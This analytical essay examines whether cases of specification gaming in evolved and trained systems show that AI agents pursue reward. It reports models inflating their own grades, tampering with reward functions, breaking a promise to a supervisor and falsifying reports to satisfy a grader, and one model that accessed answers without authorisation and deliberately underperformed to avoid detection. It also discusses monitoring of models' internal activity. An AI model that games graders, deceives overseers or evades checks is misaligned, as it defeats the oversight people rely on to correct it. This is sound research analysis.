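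Someone playing against a chess program can often predict its moves without seeing its code, by assuming it wants to win and looking for the move that would help it most. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his view, describing a system by its beliefs and goals is justified if doing so reliably predicts its behavior, whatever the system is made of. He contrasted this stance with the design stance, which predicts from what a thing is for (an alarm clock will ring at the time set), and the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics.

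Gardner (2019), replying to Okasha, argues that biologists who think of organisms as agents with goals are more likely to notice interesting patterns than those who think only about gene frequencies. People are very good at solving problems about such agents, Gardner says, and logical puzzles that defeat most people become easy when reworded that way. Gardner adds that the habit also helps biologists derive testable predictions. Likewise, an engineer who imagines a lazy or crafty opponent while writing a fitness function may spot a loophole before the search finds it. This is a good reason to think this way even if there is no opponent.

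Critics worry about the dangers of this habit. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists of "Darwinian paranoia", and Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had offered no illuminating examples and no extended argument. *Agential thinking*, which recounts the exchange, agrees that writers have rarely discussed the dangers and tries to fill the gap.

A description in terms of goals can fit anything if one has enough freedom to add beliefs, so prediction is a demanding test only if the prediction comes before the result. Wilson shows how easily one can redescribe a plant that makes no pollen by saying that it "tolerates" its mitochondrial genes, or has "decided" to put up with them. Similarly, if the walker kept hooking its legs together after someone had fixed the physics, one could say that it still believed the trick would work.

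Attributing goals to something can also lead to a correct prediction that we could have made without them. Dennett's example was a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is, though everyone already knew it would stay there. Saying that Sims's tall creature "wants" to fall over is much the same, since we can already predict the fall from gravity.

### Three versions of one entry

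The table shows three ways to write the entry on Code Bullet's walker and what a reader of each could reasonably expect to happen if someone fixed the bug.

| Version | The same robot after the fix | Later generations after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Creature as agent: "The robot figured out that it could go faster by hooking its legs together." | Tries another way to go fast | Share the robot's aim and improve on its methods |
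| Process as agent: "Evolution discovered that hooked legs were faster than walking." | No clear prediction | Find another way to score high |
| Neither: "The program copied the fastest walkers with random changes. In some of them the legs overlapped, and the physics engine pushed them along." | Makes the same kind of leg movements but no longer slides | Improve only if random changes produce something that scores higher |

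The versions also lead to different expectations if the score changes, for example to reward jumping. The first suggests that the robot will keep trying to be fast, or will start to jump if it really wanted a high score. The second suggests that later generations will jump. Under the third, the same robot keeps sliding, and jumping spreads only if some of its mutated offspring leave the ground.

Thompson ran a real test of this kind when he loaded his tone-detecting circuit onto another part of the chip. The circuit did not adapt, and its score recovered only after further selection. The second and third versions would predict this result, which counts against describing the circuit as an agent that was trying to tell the tones apart.

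The first version works better for other systems, such as Ellefsen's final networks, which could learn during their lifetimes which items were food. "It is trying to eat the nutritious items" predicts their behaviour quite well across new assignments of food and poison, but it is a bad predictor for the earlier networks that relied on alternation. The description therefore has to be justified separately for each controller, even within one project.

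The second version is useful in many of the exploit stories because it leads people to expect another loophole after each repair. *Genetic Robots* is a hobbyist's account of evolving simulated robots. The hobbyist wanted a robot that would walk back and forth across a room, and scored each one on how quickly it touched one wall and then the other. The winner was a very wide robot that collapsed, hitting the right wall and then the left. The hobbyist removed the walls, which were only adding ways that "the system could cheat", and scored distance instead. The program soon evolved a pogo stick. Its bounce depended on a particular value of gravity, but varying gravity from one generation to the next did not eliminate it. The hobbyist eventually found a bug in the code that affected the stick's top end.

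But the second version also leads people to expect too much. If evolution were trying to build Layzell's oscillator, a score that rewarded only oscillation should have been the clearest instruction, yet the early trials with such a score failed. Unlike the second version, the third predicts this failure, because selection had no differences to work on.

The second version can also make a search look like an opponent that resists correction. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers eventually "outwitted evolution's creative mischief" in the GenProg cases. A simple ranking can produce the same run of failures without any resistance. Suppose a walker can score 9 by sliding on hooked legs, 6 by hopping, 5 by shuffling or 4 by walking properly, and random changes can reach all four. If the designer fixes the sliding bug, hopping wins, and if the designer then penalizes hopping, shuffling wins.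 Proper walking wins only after a third repair. If it had scored 8, one repair would have been enough, as it was in NERO.

Wording can affect which fixes people look for. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether it is possible to design agents that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of gaming them. That is reasonable to ask of a system that models its task and could notice that something is wrong. Code Bullet's walker, if it was an ordinary evolved controller, had no beliefs about physics and no idea what walking was for. The false assumption was that speed in Box2D would mean walking, and only Code Bullet could have corrected it, by changing the simulator or the score.

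## The argument from these cases to reward-seeking agents

If Code Bullet's walker really had figured out how to raise its score, it would be natural to worry about what a more capable system might figure out. That worry can be written as an argument about reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they raise the reward, even where this departs from the task:

1. Many AI systems have scored high in ways their designers did not intend.
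2. The best explanation is that those systems pursued the score.
3. Agents trained by reinforcement learning are more capable systems of the same kind.
4. So trained agents will pursue reward.

The lists put the opening statement beyond doubt. The trouble starts with the explanation.

### Who argues this way

Few writers make the whole argument explicitly. Dharna and colleagues come close when they write that "agents treat every quirk of their world as a legitimate resource to exploit", summing up a group of anecdotes that includes Layzell's radio, an arrangement of transistors and switches. They add that ordinary constraints will become less reliable as optimisers become more capable. They therefore predict more exploits, but they do not claim that future systems will value reward itself.

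Most statements that trained agents aim at reward do not rest on the lists of exploits. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) collects several from standard works on reinforcement learning. According to one survey, the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises "some long-run measure of reinforcement". This accurately describes the problem the training algorithm has to solve. Turner thinks many experts also took it to describe what the trained agent is trying to do, and admits believing this even after a doctorate in the subject.

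The philosopher Nick Bostrom used evolved circuits to support a different conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some people had proposed building powerful AI only as a tool, meaning software that solves problems without acting as an agent. Bostrom replied that a powerful search could still be dangerous, because it might return a solution that met the stated criterion in a radically unintended way. This argument requires only a wide search and an incomplete criterion, and one of his examples, Layzell's radio, came from an experiment with both.

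Bostrom goes further in one place, writing that some evolved circuits "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them. Bird and Layzell's explanation was that the oscilloscope gave those circuits a path to ground. Bostrom also warned that a sophisticated search might begin to plan its own work and so resemble an agent. The evolved circuits are not evidence of this, because the algorithm that produced them only mutated, tested and ranked candidate circuits.

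### Whether the systems pursued their scores

The rival explanation is that a process outside the system kept whatever scored well, without the system itself pursuing the score. This fully explains the falling creatures, the 23-metre lens and the program that returned an empty list, none of which had access to a score. Evolved game players and digital organisms could have been pursuing the score, but nobody has shown that they were. Planners do search for high scores, because a programmer wrote that search into them.

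Bayes' rule shows how much an exploit should change anyone's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(exploit | pursues the score) / P(exploit | does not)

Suppose a loophole is so easy to reach that a system pursuing its score would find it 95% of the time and plain selection would find it 90% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the system was pursuing its score should raise that to about 10.5% after seeing the exploit. Now suppose the exploit takes several coordinated steps and appears on the first attempt, and plain selection would produce it only once in 1,000 tries. The same person should go from 10% to about 99%, if these are the only two explanations. A language model that writes a working attack on its evaluator at the first attempt can therefore be much better evidence of score-seeking than many evolved creatures that score well by falling over, although the model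 may also be copying a trick from its training text.

The rival explanation also applies to many trained agents. In 2017 researchers trained a simulated robot claw by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which came closer to grasping an object. The claw ended up between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be holding the object. People preferred clips that looked like this, and training made the movements in them more likely. The controller did not need any notion of a viewer for this to happen, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as learning to trick the evaluator. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

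In another example from the same collection, reinforcement learning agents in the battle game StarCraft II were winning more and more fights, and the researchers thought that training was going well. The agents had actually learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently. Training reinforced running away because it was followed by wins.

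*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies a case that looks more like the pursuit of reward. Wireheading means getting reward by taking over the reward signal. In the paper, a language model writes an answer and grades it between 0 and 1, and that grade is the model's reward. The model therefore earns the most by giving itself a 1, however bad the answer is. The experiments found inflated grades.

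Even this does not require a model that seeks reward. Suppose the model starts by awarding 0.6 half the time and 1 the other half. The textbook training rule pushes towards both grades, but harder towards 1. Since the two probabilities must add up to 100%, the probability of 0.6 falls as that of 1 rises, until the model awards full marks by habit. Researchers could test for reward-seeking by telling the model after training that low grades now earn reward, and seeing whether it switches.

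### Turner and Ringer on what reward does

Turner's essay argues that trained agents do not usually optimise reward. It calls an agent a reward optimiser if the agent reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally.

In the essay's main example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the AI was computing at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would reinforce button-pressing and become less likely to tidy up, so an AI that cares about tidying would have a reason to leave the button alone.

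Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner adds that natural selection favoured genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim to maximise it. So the fact that an agent was selected for X does not imply that it optimises X, although a particular agent may do so.

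Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes the same point more simply. The training algorithm uses reward only to adjust the model's weights, so Ringer concludes that reward selects parameters and "is not something 'given' to the model". The post compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. Later dogs sit on command, although no dog has ever been given a biscuit.

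Ringer applies the idea to CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran right. Training had rewarded "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, so it could have produced either, and we need not suppose that the agent wanted the coin and then changed its mind.

The dog-breeding comparison exaggerates, because gradient training usually adjusts a single network that keeps what it has learned. Reward can also influence the network more directly than Ringer's account suggests. Designers often let a second network that predicts reward share layers with the one that chooses actions, so information about reward can shape the features that guide behaviour. Turner limits the essay's thesis to methods that learn without a model of the environment, such as policy gradients, so the thesis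 does not cover planners.

In 2025 Turner separated two behaviours that people often call reward hacking. One is specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. The other is optimising the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner thinks that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, and the original thesis never denied that this happens.

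The line between specification gaming and reward tampering is not sharp. If a task asks for a fast program and a model changes the timer to read zero, it has tampered with the measurement but not with the function that turns the measurement into reward. Still, the distinction reveals a weakness in the argument from lists of exploits to reward-seeking agents. The listed cases are specification gaming by definition, but showing that any of the systems pursued the reward signal itself takes further evidence.

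### How far gradient training resembles selection

The argument also requires trained agents to be the same kind of system as the evolved ones. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) links the two mathematically. It considers the simplest sort of evolution, in which a single network receives small random changes to its weights and an outside rule keeps or rejects each change. The paper proves that, as the changes become very small, this process amounts to gradient descent with random noise.

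A simplified version with one weight shows why. Let the loss be a number that training tries to lower, so that a low loss corresponds to a high score, and suppose that the loss rises by g for each unit of increase in the weight. Each mutation moves the weight up or down by a small amount s, with equal probability. Downward moves reduce the loss, so the rule always keeps them. It keeps upward moves with a probability of about 1 − βgs, where β sets how strict the selection is. The average change per mutation is

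½ · (−s) + ½ · s(1 − βgs) = −½βs²g

Gradient descent changes the weight by −αg, where α is the learning rate. The evolutionary rule makes the same change on average if α = ½βs². It follows the slope without calculating it, because more of the helpful changes survive.

The proof holds for any network design, and Whitelam and colleagues also saw the match in simulations of shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary size. They cite earlier proofs of a similar link for some population-based methods under certain conditions, but say that more complicated schemes, such as those that change a network's layout, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Sims's program changed the number of limbs and joints, so these results do not cover it.

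Gradient training also searches differently from Sims's kind of evolution. The training algorithm can work out how every weight affected an action, whereas a mutation tries one random combination of changes. This is a large part of why gradient training works for networks with billions of weights. But gradient training moves in small steps from where it starts, while a single mutation can add a limb. A reinforcement learning agent also learns from its own behaviour, so it is never rewarded for an action it never tries, however large the reward would have been.

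Whether an agent learns an exploit can depend on where its training starts. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI trained networks to play Minecraft by imitating videos of people, then trained them further by reinforcement learning. A glitch in the game let a player make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. Dharna and colleagues report that a network that had imitated the full range of videos learned to exploit the glitch during reinforcement learning. A network specialised in the first few minutes of play did not, perhaps because it was already good at crafting basic tools properly. The glitch was available to both networks, so knowing the reward function would not have been enough to predict the difference.

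The evolved cases do not support the prediction that trained agents will pursue reward, whether or not gradient training resembles selection. If gradient training is just a faster kind of selection, it can produce exploits as selection does, without a network that pursues its score. If it is a different kind of process, falling creatures and evolved circuits are weak evidence about what it produces. The prediction needs evidence about what training puts inside a network.

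### The same exploit from different methods

The lists are more useful as evidence that similar exploits turn up under different methods. Dharna and colleagues compare Sims's falling creatures with later results by David Ha. They also compare Cully's upside-down six-legged robot with Batra's humanoid that slid along on its hips. They conclude that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm.

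This conclusion is reasonable, but the pairs are less independent than they look. *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) let an agent adjust its body as well as its movements. Although its title refers to reinforcement learning, its method had something in common with evolution, since its plots show population-based training and it reports the performance of the best agent in the population.

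Batra's team searched for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, including none, although they had assumed that zero contact was impossible. Cully's method also sorted gaits by how long each foot touched the ground. Both methods were set up to find a way to move without using the feet, so it is not very surprising that both found one. Batra's team had also removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot falls over.

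*Reinforcement learning for freeform robot design* (2023) provides a cleaner parallel to Sims. The researchers used PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, to train a network that designs robot bodies out of small blocks. The reward was the distance the finished robot moved, and the network received it only after its last design step. The researchers warn that such a reward can favour ever taller bodies that move by falling, but they don't say whether they saw this happen. To prevent it, they let each robot settle under gravity before recording its starting position, almost exactly as Sims had done. The training changes only the design network, so a body that falls has not learned to fall.

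We would expect an exploit to recur if the score and the environment make it available and several kinds of search can reach it. A shared motive would also predict recurrence, but the falling bodies show that none is needed. The lists therefore support the general claim that optimising an imperfect score tends to lead to unintended solutions, whatever the search method. Bostrom uses the radio to make a similar point.

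A stronger search may also find exploits that weaker ones miss. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded agents for standing next to a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, then waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their agent explored more widely because a language model's judgments of progress formed part of its reward. This gives some reason to expect more capable systems to find more exploits, even if their motives don't change.

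### How a trained agent could come to pursue reward

None of this shows that trained agents do not pursue reward, and there are several good replies to Turner and Ringer.

A trained network may contain an algorithm that optimises reward. A network with memory that plays a bandit game is a small example, since it changes levers when the payoffs change even though its weights are frozen. If it also received a signal showing which lever would pay, training could teach it to use that signal and switch levers without first losing. The outer algorithm might be a simple policy gradient that does no planning, but this doesn't limit what the trained network can do. Conversely, a fast network trained to copy a planner's choices may do no planning itself.

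Natural selection also shows that selection can produce goals and not only habits. It has no foresight or aims, yet it produced people, who make plans and want things, and who may play a game of Go only to win. But the goals that selection produces can differ from what it selected for. People mostly want things other than genetic fitness, such as food, company and children. These used to go along with fitness, but many people now use contraception.

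Another reply concerns flaws in the reward. Turner is right that selection cannot separate two aims that always earn the same reward, but in practice two aims seldom earn exactly the same. Suppose that a grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers. An agent that simply does the task earns 0.95 on average, while one that correctly anticipates the grader earns 1. If agents reproduce in proportion to their scores, the ratio of the second kind to the first grows by a factor of 1/0.95 each round. If there is one agent of the second kind for every 100 of the first at the start, the two kinds will be equally common after about 90 rounds, but if there are none of the second kind, selection alone will not produce any.

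For this reason, it matters whether a network tends to think about reward at all before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner expected an agent early in training to know nothing about reward, so reinforcement learning would have no thoughts about it to strengthen. By 2025 Turner had dropped this argument for language models, whose original training text discusses reward, graders and misbehaving AI. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than before, partly because a model may copy the stereotype of an AI that always wants more reward.

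This also weakens the comparison with natural selection. For nearly all of history, no human had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have strengthened anyone's plans to maximise it. A language model, by contrast, has the concept of reward from the start. Even the 2022 essay allowed that training on a broad mixture of tasks might favour reward-based thinking, because reward is the one thing all the tasks share.

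Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that reliably prefers reward to completing the task and interferes with the reward signal to get it. One piece of evidence comes from Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2024), who trained language models on a series of tasks that progressed from easily discovered forms of gaming, such as flattering the user, to rarer and more blatant ones. The models rewrote their own reward function in well under 1% of trials. This result concerns only tampering, and a model could pursue reward in many ways without changing the reward function.

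### What an unsampled list can support

A list of examples is good evidence that something can happen, and one sound case refutes a claim that it never does. The falling creature shows that an exploit does not require an agent with a goal, and the radio shows that exploits can occur outside simulators. Designers can also use the lists to look for loopholes in a new scoring rule.

The lists don't show how often each method produces exploits, because they leave out every run that went as planned. The April 2024 copy of the master list has 26 evolved cases and 28 from reinforcement learning and other gradient training, but nobody knows how many experiments of each kind researchers have run. If they had run 10,000 evolutionary experiments and 1,000,000 with gradient training, the rates would be 0.26% and 0.0028%, and evolution would look about 90 times as prone to exploits. If the two totals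 were swapped, gradient training would look over 100 times as prone.

The same gap affects claims about how common exploits are. Dharna and colleagues write that creativity and mischief in AI "are the rule and not the exception". They may be right, but 26 selected stories cannot show it. Such a claim needs studies that count failures among all attempts, as Qi, Long and colleagues did when they checked every bug that GenProg was supposed to have fixed.

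A longer list also cannot make up for weak evidence about motive. People who compile these lists include a system because it exploited something, whether or not it pursued its score. Adding 60 more cases that selection explains as well as score-seeking does would barely change the odds between the two explanations.

### Evidence about language models

The most direct evidence on motive comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any automatic process that scores the model's work. They changed the model's belief and observed the effect on its behaviour.

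The researchers wrote thousands of imitation news articles, memos and textbooks that treated the grader's preference as a fact, and trained the model on them. They chose this over stating the preference in a prompt, which a model might recognise as a test. The documents described what the grader liked but never showed an AI acting on it.

Early trials ran into a problem. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The final design therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model read that the grader wanted style f and users wanted the opposite, and another copy read the reverse. With R for the share of answers in style f, the measure was

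gap = R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. Other versions of the comparison replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or with invented European laws. The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so a right answer could not confound the comparison.

They applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning continued. The results changed little in comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, which counts against the idea that later versions had merely become more responsive to the documents in general.

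A second experiment involved a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

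In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version of the model mostly followed the grader in both, and a test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report gave a similar result.

This experiment resembles the changed-score test for evolved controllers, except that the researchers changed the model's belief about the score rather than the score itself, and had to alter the model's weights to do it. A network that had only learned a fixed habit would behave much the same after training on either set of documents. The late version of o3 did not, so a habit of finishing tasks cannot fully explain its behaviour.

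Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 after Kimi K2.5 did. The documents never mentioned test files, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than editing them.

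The rising trend comes from only one training run and was weaker on two of the four main coding tests. Most of the tasks were also short. The method worked reliably only after many adjustments to the documents, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to something else.

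The results do not contradict Turner's prediction either. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task has still finished the task, and it has not touched the reward signal. An example from a late version of o3 comes closer to what Turner described. A user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the request to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose that transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

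A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. "To get a higher reward, I should do this" might state a goal, or it might be a loose way of saying "to do well" or an echo of text about AI. The early and late versions of o3 wrote about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring this out. From their words alone, the two versions would have looked much more alike than they did when their beliefs changed.

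Models sometimes reason about graders without aiming for the highest score. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This looks more like an attempt to avoid being caught than simply an attempt to score highly.

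Researchers can also look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite findings by Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This shows that the model had an internal state that represented the grader and affected its behaviour, although such a state could also help a model understand what a task requires. No one has reported anything similar for an evolved exploiter.

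### Why the evolved cases do not settle it the other way

It would be just as wrong to argue that because evolved exploiters did not pursue their scores and gradient training resembles selection, trained agents do not pursue reward. A falling pole had no information about its score and would not have scored higher if it had. A language model in training has already been trained on text about graders, can often see test files, and works through many different tasks in which a good guess about the grader may increase its reward.

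The Bayes' rule calculation applies here too. If an agent that doesn't pursue the score is almost as likely to produce an exploit as one that does, then seeing the exploit is hardly any evidence either way. A controller that blocks the camera with its claw may have learned only certain movements, or it may understand what the viewer will see. To tell which, someone would have to move the camera or look inside the controller.
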